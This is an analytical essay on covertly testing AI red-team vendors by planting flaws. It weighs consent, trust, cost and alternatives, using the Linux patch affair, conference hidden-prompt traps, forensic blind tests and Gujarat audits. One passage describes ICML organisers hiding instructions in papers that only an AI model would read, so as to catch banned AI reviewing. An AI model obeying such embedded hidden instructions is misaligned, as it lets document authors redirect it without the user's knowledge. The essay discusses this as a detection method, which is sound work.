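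A few days later the researchers apologised in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), explaining that they had not asked for permission because the developers would then have been watching for the patches. A client who runs a covert test has the same reason for staying silent. The researchers did say they would not publish the three faulty patches without permission from the developers who had replied, because publication would identify those developers.

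The university said the student's group had sent the April patches in good faith, though it admitted they were poor. Machek pointed out that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the developers owed the university an apology too. The earlier test had left the developers so suspicious that they mistook clumsy but honest work for an attack. Three deliberately faulty patches also led to a lot of checking. By one reader's count, in a comment under *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the kernel's advisory board thanked 85 developers for re-examining the university's code.

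The researchers had told an ethics board about the project and said that the board had exempted them from full review. Critics thought this was a mistake. One of the academics who had first complained about the paper argued, in another comment on the board's report, that wasted time is a harm. This critic accepted that researchers can't ask for consent in some important studies, but wanted an independent committee to oversee such studies closely. The researchers had submitted the paper to a conference of the IEEE, a professional body. According to a third comment, the IEEE found that the paper had not followed ethical guidelines, and it was no longer due to appear. The university later called the project "inappropriately designed". An ethics board's approval is therefore weak evidence that a project is acceptable if the board doesn't understand whom the project could harm.

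A covert vendor test resembles this case in its method. In both, somebody hides a flaw from skilled people to see how well they do their normal work. But there are three differences in the buyer's favour:

- **Payment.** Companies employ many kernel developers, but the university paid nobody for the time its patches took up. The vendor receives its normal fee.
- **Ownership.** Linux runs on other people's computers, so a bug that slipped through could have harmed strangers. The retailer puts its flaws in a copy of its own system.
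- **Authority.** Nobody in charge of the kernel knew about the patches. The retailer's head of security approved the test and can stop it at any time.

These differences mostly concern safety and cost, and they do less to answer the objection about consent. The head of security has authority over the retailer's agent but not over the vendor's staff, whom the retailer doesn't employ. Another reader of the board's report argued that companies have a stronger justification for sending their own employees fake phishing emails, because a senior manager has approved the exercise and staff have usually accepted monitoring as part of the job. On consent, a wholly unannounced test is closer to the Linux case than to a phishing exercise.

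### Time spent on an invented problem

Martyn's editor says that reviewing a paper takes at least a couple of hours. The 221 reports in the journal's study were all on a paper that the journal had already accepted. They would therefore have taken more than 440 hours, mostly unpaid, that a doctor could have spent on patients.

A red-team vendor at least gets paid. If its testers took as long as the independent ones to find the retailer's two planted flaws, they would spend 10 of their 60 hours on them. The fee covers those hours, but some testers will still resent them, since they presumably want their work to make somebody safer. The fee also doesn't justify putting testers at risk, as the malicious script in the freelancer experiment did.

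The retailer's customers also lose some protection, even though their safety is what justifies the test. The vendor reported eight natural flaws. If it found them in the other 50 hours, each took about six hours, and another 10 hours might have turned up one or two more. The true figure is probably lower, because testers tend to find the easiest flaws first.

The buyer's customers benefit from the test only if later searches improve, because the vendor corrects its methods or the buyer hires a better vendor. The buyer should therefore decide beforehand what it will do if the vendor misses the planted flaws. If it intends to renew the contract regardless of the result, it has no good reason to take up the testers' time or divert search time that would otherwise benefit its customers.

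### Punishing one tester for one miss

Good testers will miss some planted flaws. Suppose a vendor has 20 testers who each find 90% of planted flaws, and each is given one. On average two will miss theirs, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. A manager who dismisses anyone who misses a flaw will mostly dismiss good testers who were unlucky.

Besides leaving names out of its results, the retailer can require the vendor not to discipline anyone over a single miss. It can't fully enforce this, because the vendor can find another reason to fire a tester. But testers face a worse version of this danger from natural flaws, because if an attacker exploits one they overlooked, the vendor will look for somebody to blame after customers have already been harmed. Missing a planted flaw in a copy of the system harms no customer, so the vendor can learn from it calmly.

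Hidden traps can justify penalties for individuals when they reveal a broken promise. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let reviewers choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed some uses of it. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid in each paper an instruction that only an AI model would normally read. It told the model to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000.

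The organisers found 795 reviews by 506 people who had broken the ban, and checked each case by hand. They rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of those people, presumably including some with co-authors who had done nothing wrong. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

No buyer can be that certain that a missed flaw means careless work. Agarwal and colleagues also stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The equivalent in red-teaming would be a tester who reports trying 500 prompts when the logs contain only 40. A vendor could fairly discipline that tester, whether or not there was a planted flaw, but a tester who tried all 500 and still missed the flaw has broken no promise.

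### When testers expect traps

The objection about trust applies to every later engagement, even those with no planted flaws. A tester who expects traps may stop calling the retailer about half-formed suspicions, because a wrong guess might look foolish or the retailer might not answer truthfully. The retailer would then lose early warnings about real flaws. It might also lose useful conversation about its system, since a vendor that feels watched has a reason to route everything through a manager.

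The Minnesota affair had a similar effect on Guenter Roeck, a kernel developer. According to Edge, he wrote afterwards that he was now much less inclined to accept small repairs from people he didn't know. His caution also affected honest newcomers who had nothing to do with the test.

Reviewers have made the same complaint about AI conferences. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the reaction when NeurIPS, another large conference, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who gave them to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist and reviewer for the conference, wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer had noticed the hidden text while converting a file and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there to cheat.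 He withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper. The organisers say they have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who doesn't report it won't get that message. A red-team vendor could similarly harm the retailer's software supplier by blaming it for a planted flaw.

Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that the traps had met with "overwhelming support" because people were tired of colleagues who copied AI-written reviews. Shah is defending his own project, but his explanation is plausible, since careless reviewers make the system worse for everyone else. Careful red-team vendors could welcome planted flaws for the same reason, if the flaws exposed rivals who charge for a full search but deliver an automated scan.

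The buyer can also reward the vendor for sharing suspicions. The retailer's marking scheme could count a phone call about odd order data as a find and ignore suspicions that turn out to be wrong. If the retailer never lies about the system, the vendor can still rely on the answers it gets. These measures probably won't help much with a vendor that has just discovered a test it was never warned about.

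### How much to tell the vendor beforehand

A buyer can tell vendors something about its testing without saying which engagement is a test. The weakest form of disclosure is a general notice. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tells all its reviewers every year, and in every invitation, that it may use data on their performance to assess the journal's quality and for research. It reports the results anonymously, and reviewers may refuse. No reviewer refused in the study reported in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012). They may have approved, or they may not have read the whole email. Either way, reviewers can't learn from such a notice that a paper might be fake.

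When market researchers sent mystery shoppers into a client's own shops, the 2014 code of conduct of the UK's Market Research Society required the client to tell staff that their service might be checked this way. The client also had to tell them what it would do with the results, including whether it would report on individuals, and whether the results could affect anyone's terms of employment. Staff who worked for the client's agents or authorised distributors also had to know that checks might happen. A competitor's staff can't be warned, so researchers had to keep those workers' identities secret.

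A red-team vendor is more like an agent than a competitor, since it works for the client under a contract. By the standard of the mystery-shopping code, its testers should know that flaws may be planted and whether anyone will record their results by name. If anything, red-teamers have a stronger claim to a warning than shop assistants, because a planted flaw can take up hours of their time, while a mystery shopper usually takes up a few minutes of an assistant's.

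| Degree of consent | What the vendor knows beforehand | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The Linux patches; the submissions by Cobey and colleagues | Nobody agreed to be deceived |
| General notice | The client may assess the quality of the work | *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | Too vague to cover planted flaws |
| Announced programme | Some engagements may contain planted flaws | The Houston forensic laboratory | Individual testers may not have agreed |
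| Full declaration | This engagement is a test | Schroter and colleagues, except for the planted errors | The vendor may work harder than usual |

### What an announced programme leaves unanswered

Most of the consent objection no longer applies if the buyer tells the vendor about the programme in advance. The vendor can then refuse, ask for a higher fee or negotiate the rules. If it accepts, it agrees not to know which engagements contain planted flaws, much as athletes agree to random drug tests without knowing the dates.

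A general warning needn't ruin the test either. The ICML trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and was easy to get around, yet it caught 506 people. This suggests that careless people stay careless after a general warning, although copying text from a chatbot takes less thought than a red-team engagement. Vendors also have more to lose, so a warning could make them more careful, but that would at least make the buyer's customers safer.

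People who are tested blind may also come to accept it. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* reports a survey of examiners who compare fingerprints from crime scenes. On the whole they did not hold strong views about blind tests, but those whose laboratories already used them viewed them more favourably. Experience may have made the tests seem less threatening, or laboratories with willing staff may have been the first to adopt them. The Houston laboratory made a game of spotting the tests, with small prizes, which probably made its programme easier to like. A vendor's testers might be less relaxed, since an outside client can end the contract that pays their salaries.

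The vendor's signature doesn't mean its testers have agreed. The sales director who signs the contract may never mention planted flaws to the person who does the work. The client can require the vendor to tell its testers about the programme before assigning them, and to let anyone who objects work for another client without penalty. A large vendor could do this easily, but at a firm with three testers, there may be no other client for the person who objects to work for.

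Pressure can also make the vendor's consent less meaningful. A small firm that earns half its income from one retailer will often sign almost anything the retailer sends. The retailer should let the vendor leave the testing programme at the next renewal without automatically losing the contract. Otherwise, only a vendor that can afford to lose the client is free to refuse the tests.

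## What covert testing costs and which less deceptive checks compete with it

Even with the vendor's consent, a covert test takes money and time that the buyer could spend on other checks. Buyers of AI red-teaming don't seem to have published what such a test costs, so the table gives a rough budget for the appliance retailer's test. The testers' 24 hours and the vendor's 10 hours come from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented.

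| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers who try the flaws first | 24 hours at $250 | $6,000 |
| Staff time to plant, disguise and check the flaws, read the logs and meet the vendor | 45 hours at $100 | $4,500 |
| Removing the flaws and testing the repair | 10 hours at $100 | $1,000 |
| Outside lawyer | 5 hours at $400 | $2,000 |
| Vendor hours spent on the planted flaws | 10 hours at $250 | $2,500 |
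| Allowance for a dispute | 20% chance of a $5,000 bill | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **$17,000** |

At $250 an hour, the 60-hour engagement costs $15,000, which is less than the cost of checking the vendor. The retailer would have paid the $15,000 anyway, because the vendor also looks for natural flaws. If the retailer had invented a product for the test, the whole fee would count as a cost of checking, and the total would rise to $29,500.

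Most of these costs grow more slowly than the engagement. The same $17,000 test would add only 11% to a 600-hour job costing $150,000. For a small job, though, the retailer has to decide whether two planted flaws are worth more than the 68 extra hours of ordinary testing it could buy with that money.

### What Houston spent

The Houston forensic laboratory, which adds false cases to its analysts' workload, has published what it spends on supplies. The table combines figures from Hundl and colleagues, who also give the price of the declared tests the laboratory buys from outside.

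| Section | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Declared tests, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | $16,000 | $122 | $16,716 | $28,901 | $1,765 |
| Firearms | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,245 |
| Seized drugs | $0 | $0 | $5,300 | $165 | $3,060 |
| Forensic biology | – | $0 | $1,840 | $0 | $8,262 |
| Fingerprints | – | $0 | $0 | $20 | $6,060 |
| Digital forensics | – | – | $0 | $378 | $2,490 |
| Audio and video | – | – | – | $221 | $4,125 |
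| Miscellaneous | – | – | $1,210 | $334 | – |
| **Total** | **$16,000** | **$122** | **$25,066** | **$30,019** | **$28,007** |

Toxicology accounts for 87% of the four-year cost because the laboratory has to buy blood with a known alcohol content. The first 400 tubes cost $16,000 and lasted through 2016. Costs later rose as the caseload grew and the standard kit went from two tubes to three. The other sections spent very little, partly because the police donated drugs and guns.

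These figures exclude labour, which is probably the largest cost. Five people in the quality division share the work, although one does most of it. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. If we assume each costs $75,000 a year, the two would cost five times as much as the 2018 supplies. At that year's target of about 70 false cases a month, staff and supplies together would cost roughly $210 a case.

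An outside buyer can't expect to pay as little as Houston does. Houston doesn't count the time its analysts spend on false cases, since they are already on its payroll and it has to check their competence anyway, but a buyer pays the vendor by the hour for that time. Houston also spreads two salaries over hundreds of cases a year, while a retailer that buys four engagements might run one test. But the buyer owns the target and is already the client, so it doesn't need the kind of outside help that Houston needed from the police.

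### Fifteen false DNA cases

A trial funded by the US Justice Department shows what covert testing costs when outsiders organise it. In 1991, Congress had considered compulsory blind tests for DNA laboratories after hearing incorrect testimony that medical laboratories already had to take them. Peterson and Gaensslen ran the trial, using ten false cases in 1997 and five in 1999, and report on it in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (2001).

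The laboratories, 39 in the first round and 30 in the second, had agreed to be possible targets but didn't know whether they would be tested. A contractor used blood and other samples from volunteers to make evidence of invented assaults. Police forces submitted most of the cases, and laboratories that don't analyse DNA passed on the rest. The researchers also sent copies of the evidence to seven reference laboratories, which knew about the trial, to find out what results a competent laboratory would get.

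Some police forces refused to take part, saying that the paperwork would amount to a false official statement, that deceiving the laboratory would break its trust, or that they already had full confidence in its work.

Staff at one laboratory recognised a test after an examiner noticed small discrepancies in the collection times on the packaging and saw that the slides weren't smeared the way local hospital staff did it. The supervisor passed the case on without comment, so the DNA analysts still didn't know it was a test. In another city, a police officer who had agreed to submit a case told the laboratory's director about it. The researchers learned of the leak from an outsider and went ahead anyway. The test stayed secret by luck, because the laboratory's managers assumed that the researchers had taken the case elsewhere.

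A third case stalled when the laboratory asked for a sample of the victim's blood. The police argued with the laboratory instead of telling the researchers, who could have supplied one. Laboratories completed 13 or 14 of the 15 cases (Peterson and Gaensslen give both figures) and got every one right, taking from 25 days to 17 months. By the 5% standard, 13 correct results out of 13 rule out only success rates below about 79%.

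Each test cost an estimated $3,120, not counting staff benefits:

- $1,220 for seven days of staff time
- $1,200 for travel
- $500 for making the evidence
- $200 for other supplies.

The fake evidence made up only 16% of the total cost. Most of the money went to planning the cases and visiting the people who would submit them. Peterson and Gaensslen estimated that blind tests cost between 7 and 50 times as much as declared ones, and that testing 150 laboratories once a year would cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million.

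The project's advisory panel recommended delaying a national programme until it was clear whether accreditation and stricter outside audits of old cases would serve the same purpose. Some members saw little evidence of a serious problem in DNA laboratories and feared that blind tests would take resources from existing checks. Others thought blind tests would yield essential information, and many had no strong view. Their advice doesn't settle the question for AI red-teaming, which doesn't yet have a mature accreditation system. But a red-team buyer should expect a similar division of effort, since a one-line change to a chatbot's instructions takes minutes to make but weeks to keep secret.

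### Why transport employers stopped sending blind specimens

For almost 30 years, US transport employers had to test drug laboratories covertly by sending them blind specimens. The Department of Transportation based its first drug-testing rule, in 1988, closely on guidelines the health department had published that April. The guidelines included quality-control measures for laboratories, so the blind specimens presumably checked whether employers could trust the results. Regulators had reason to worry, because drug laboratories had done badly in covert tests during the 1970s.

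*What are the requirements for submitting blind specimens to a laboratory?* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a later version of the rule, which applied to employers with at least 2,000 covered workers. If they sent a laboratory 100 or more specimens a year, they also had to send it blind specimens equal to 1% of that number. The Department of Transportation's *Subpart F* sets the maximum at 50 blind specimens a quarter, which an employer would reach at 5,000 specimens a quarter. An employer that sent only 100 specimens a year had to send one blind specimen, and would have learned almost nothing about the laboratory from it.

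In January 2017 the Department of Transportation proposed to end the blind-specimen requirement. It had analysed the programme's past data and concluded that the burdens "may not be cost-beneficial" (*Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs*, 2017). It issued the final rule that November (Department of Transportation, 2017), and the requirement ended on 1 January 2018. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the department ended it to spare employers the cost and paperwork, and because it thought laboratories had become accurate enough to make blind specimens unnecessary.

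Arithmetic supports the department's reasoning. Suppose a blind specimen costs an employer $50 (an invented price). Employers then spend about $1,700 for each error they uncover if laboratories get 3% of specimens wrong, and $50,000 if laboratories get 0.1% wrong. Covert tests are therefore better value when mistakes are common, but nobody knows how often AI red-team vendors miss flaws they should find.

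The tests may also have helped keep the error rate low, if laboratories took more care because any specimen might be a test. The department could accept the risk of dropping them because employers still had to use laboratories certified by the health department. Other regulators kept their tests. *Blind performance testing*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still set out a procedure for nuclear sites in January 2025. The collector puts fictional initials on the specimen bottles and tells the reviewing doctor, but not the laboratory, that the specimen is a test.

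### Checking pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that outside checks can improve paid inspectors' work comes from a check that used no planted flaws. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

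The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
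- Engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

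The researchers also sent engineers to some of those plants without warning to see how auditors had behaved under the old system. Auditors had reported soot and dust above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while the engineers found levels above it at 59%. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of plants, where a false reading would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the change.

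About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of this difference in average pollution came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their effect shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

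The improvement can't all be attributed to the repeat measurements, because the researchers tested the four parts as a single package. They thought the parts depended on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some risk of a repeat measurement. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, though that comparison wasn't randomised. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped, since auditors who had recently had one at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system.

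Gujarat's auditors had a motive to lie that many red-team vendors lack. A company that wants to find its own flaws has no reason to reward a vendor for missing them. The experiment is more relevant when a company hires a vendor to reassure customers or regulators, because the company and the vendor may then both prefer a report that lists few flaws.

Duflo and colleagues also mention Rahman (2012), who makes a theoretical argument for something very close to a planted flaw. An employer randomly changes something and sees whether the worker reports it. Duflo and colleagues considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies unpredictably. Repeat measurements work less well in red-teaming. An engineer can measure how much soot a chimney emits, but nobody can measure how many flaws a chatbot has, and a second tester may miss the same ones as the first.

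### What other checks reveal

| Check | Effort | Skill | Coverage | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert planted flaw | Routine effort, if testers don't recognise the test | Ability to find flaws like the planted ones | Only the areas with planted flaws | High |
| Withheld known flaw | Routine effort | Ability to find flaws that an earlier search also found | Only the areas with known flaws | Low, because the buyer only stays silent |
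| Second vendor on the same target | Hard to separate from skill | How the two vendors compare | Natural flaws that one vendor missed, but not those both missed | None |
| Re-testing a sample of the work | Whether the vendor did what it reported | Whether it interpreted the results correctly | Little beyond what the vendor tried | None |
| Review of logs | What the testers tried, and for how long | Partly, to an expert reader | Which areas they neglected | None |
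| Declared test | Best effort only | Skill at its best | Only the areas with planted flaws | None |

The closest alternative to secretly planting a flaw is to withhold a real one that the retailer already knows about. The retailer would not have to build a flaw, but it would still have to record the known one, keep it secret and mark the vendor's report. It would also need a flaw that is suitably hard to find, and a company that repairs its system promptly may not have one.

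A second vendor costs another $15,000, slightly less than the retailer's covert test, and spends all of its time on natural flaws. The retailer can use the overlap between the two reports to estimate how much the first vendor missed. Suppose the second vendor finds ten natural flaws, and five of them are among the eight that the first vendor reported. The first vendor's estimated find rate is then 50%, which puts the estimated total at 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 flaws. The two vendors found 13 different flaws between them, so about three remain that neither found.

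This estimate assumes that a flaw one vendor finds is no easier than average for the other to find, which is rarely true. For example, suppose a system has 10 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and two vendors each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reports 8 + 2 = 10 flaws, a true find rate of 33%. On average, 6.6 of those flaws are the same (10 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.1), because both vendors find mostly easy ones. The buyer would calculate a find rate of 66% and a total of about 15 flaws, half the real number. The error could be even larger if the vendors use the same attack software. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the buyer knows they are there even if every vendor misses them.

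The two vendors also need the same instructions. In the second round of the DNA trial, one of the five reference laboratories didn't get comparable results. The researchers took responsibility, because they had explained the case to a supervisor who may not have passed everything on to the analysts. A second red-team vendor may likewise miss a flaw because it received a vaguer account of the scope.

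Re-testing a sample is cheaper. Repeating a fifth of the vendor's work would take another tester 12 hours and cost the retailer $3,000. The retailer could announce the 20% chance of re-testing, as in Gujarat, because the vendor can't know which fifth the retailer will choose. The tester would need a saved copy of the system and would have to repeat each prompt several times.

Re-testing can miss something important that a vendor left out, even if the vendor did everything it reported correctly. Peterson and Gaensslen found signs of this problem in a survey of 11 expert witnesses who reviewed DNA cases. Among the few who had repeated a laboratory's tests, 80% found no significant difference. But of those who had tested items the laboratory hadn't, two thirds got important or unexpected results, in an average of 34% of such cases. The sample is tiny, and experts tend to see disputed cases.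 Still, a buyer that re-tests a vendor's work should spend some of the hours on areas the vendor didn't test.

The buyer can read the vendor's logs to find areas that the vendor barely tested, such as order data that got only two of 60 hours. This needs no deception if the contract says that the buyer keeps the logs. However, logs are poor evidence of skill, because a program can send thousands of nearly identical prompts overnight, while an expert may find a serious flaw in six. A reader who doesn't already know the flaw can also easily miss where a tester almost found it.

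Declared tests are the cheapest way to measure skill, because an organiser can give the same test to many vendors and needs no cover story. They can't replace covert tests for measuring ordinary effort. But log review and re-testing still work when the vendor knows about them, so a buyer can combine them with declared tests without deceiving anyone. The main thing missing would be a known flaw hidden in routine work.

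### Who could run a shared scheme

A programme also has costs that don't depend on the number of tests, such as training staff and keeping the procedure up to date. Suppose these come to $40,000 a year, each test costs $17,000, and the retailer plants flaws in a quarter of its *N* engagements. The average cost per engagement is:

$40,000 ÷ *N* + 0.25 × $17,000

With four engagements a year, that is $14,250, almost as much as the $15,000 fee. If the retailer will spend at most half the fee on checking, it needs at least 13 engagements a year. The $40,000 is invented, so this threshold is only an illustration. A smaller buyer could still run a single test when it has a particular reason to doubt a vendor, but it shouldn't set up its own permanent programme.

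Ten retailers with four engagements each could share the fixed costs and lower the average to $5,250. The transport rule allowed similar pooling, since it also applied to companies that ran drug tests for groups of employers and counted all the group's workers together. A group of buyers would also collect results faster, and could eventually estimate the general find rate that individual buyers lack.

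A group of clients can also deter careless work with fewer planted flaws. Under the earlier deterrence formula, the share of engagements that need a planted flaw falls as the vendor's loss from a miss rises. If one retailer has to plant flaws in 25% of its engagements, a group of ten equally large retailers would need to do so in only 2.5%, provided they would all drop the vendor after a miss. But few vendors would accept the risk of losing ten clients over one mistake, and a joint decision to drop a vendor could break competition law. The group would do better to share results, with the vendor's permission, and let each member decide for itself. The contract clause suggested earlier forbids such sharing, so it would need to be changed.

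Sharing planted flaws among members makes them easier for vendors to recognise. A central team could reuse flaws whose difficulty it had already measured, but a vendor that works for three members might see the same heater gap three times. Peterson and Gaensslen had the same worry about reusing blood and semen donors, since a national database would link the same person's DNA to several supposed crimes. They deliberately set up two such links, and the database found one.

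The British Home Office's programme shows that a central team can work on a small scale. Peterson and Gaensslen describe a special unit there that made false cases for about eight forensic laboratories. The laboratories' quality managers decided how many cases to run and what counted as an acceptable answer. The Home Office considered the programme a success. Police forces came to cooperate fully, and Peterson and Gaensslen thought that a unified command made this easier. Ten competing retailers have no common command, and each would have to show the central team its system's weaknesses.

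An accreditation body could make covert tests a condition of approval, so that vendors couldn't avoid them by choosing less demanding clients. If it could also assign vendors and pay them from a central fund, it could copy more of the Gujarat system than any group of buyers could. But it would need a source of funding. The researchers raised the Gujarat fund for their study, and the DNA panel doubted that the laboratories' accreditation body had the resources even for stricter audits. A body that depends on vendors' fees may also feel pressure to make its tests easy, as the main provider of firearms tests has.

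The body would also need engagements in which to plant the flaws. If it posed as a client, it would have to pay the full fee and invent a target. It would be better for real clients to volunteer their own systems and plant the flaws themselves, while the body checks how hard the flaws are to find, keeps the answer key and grades the vendors' reports.
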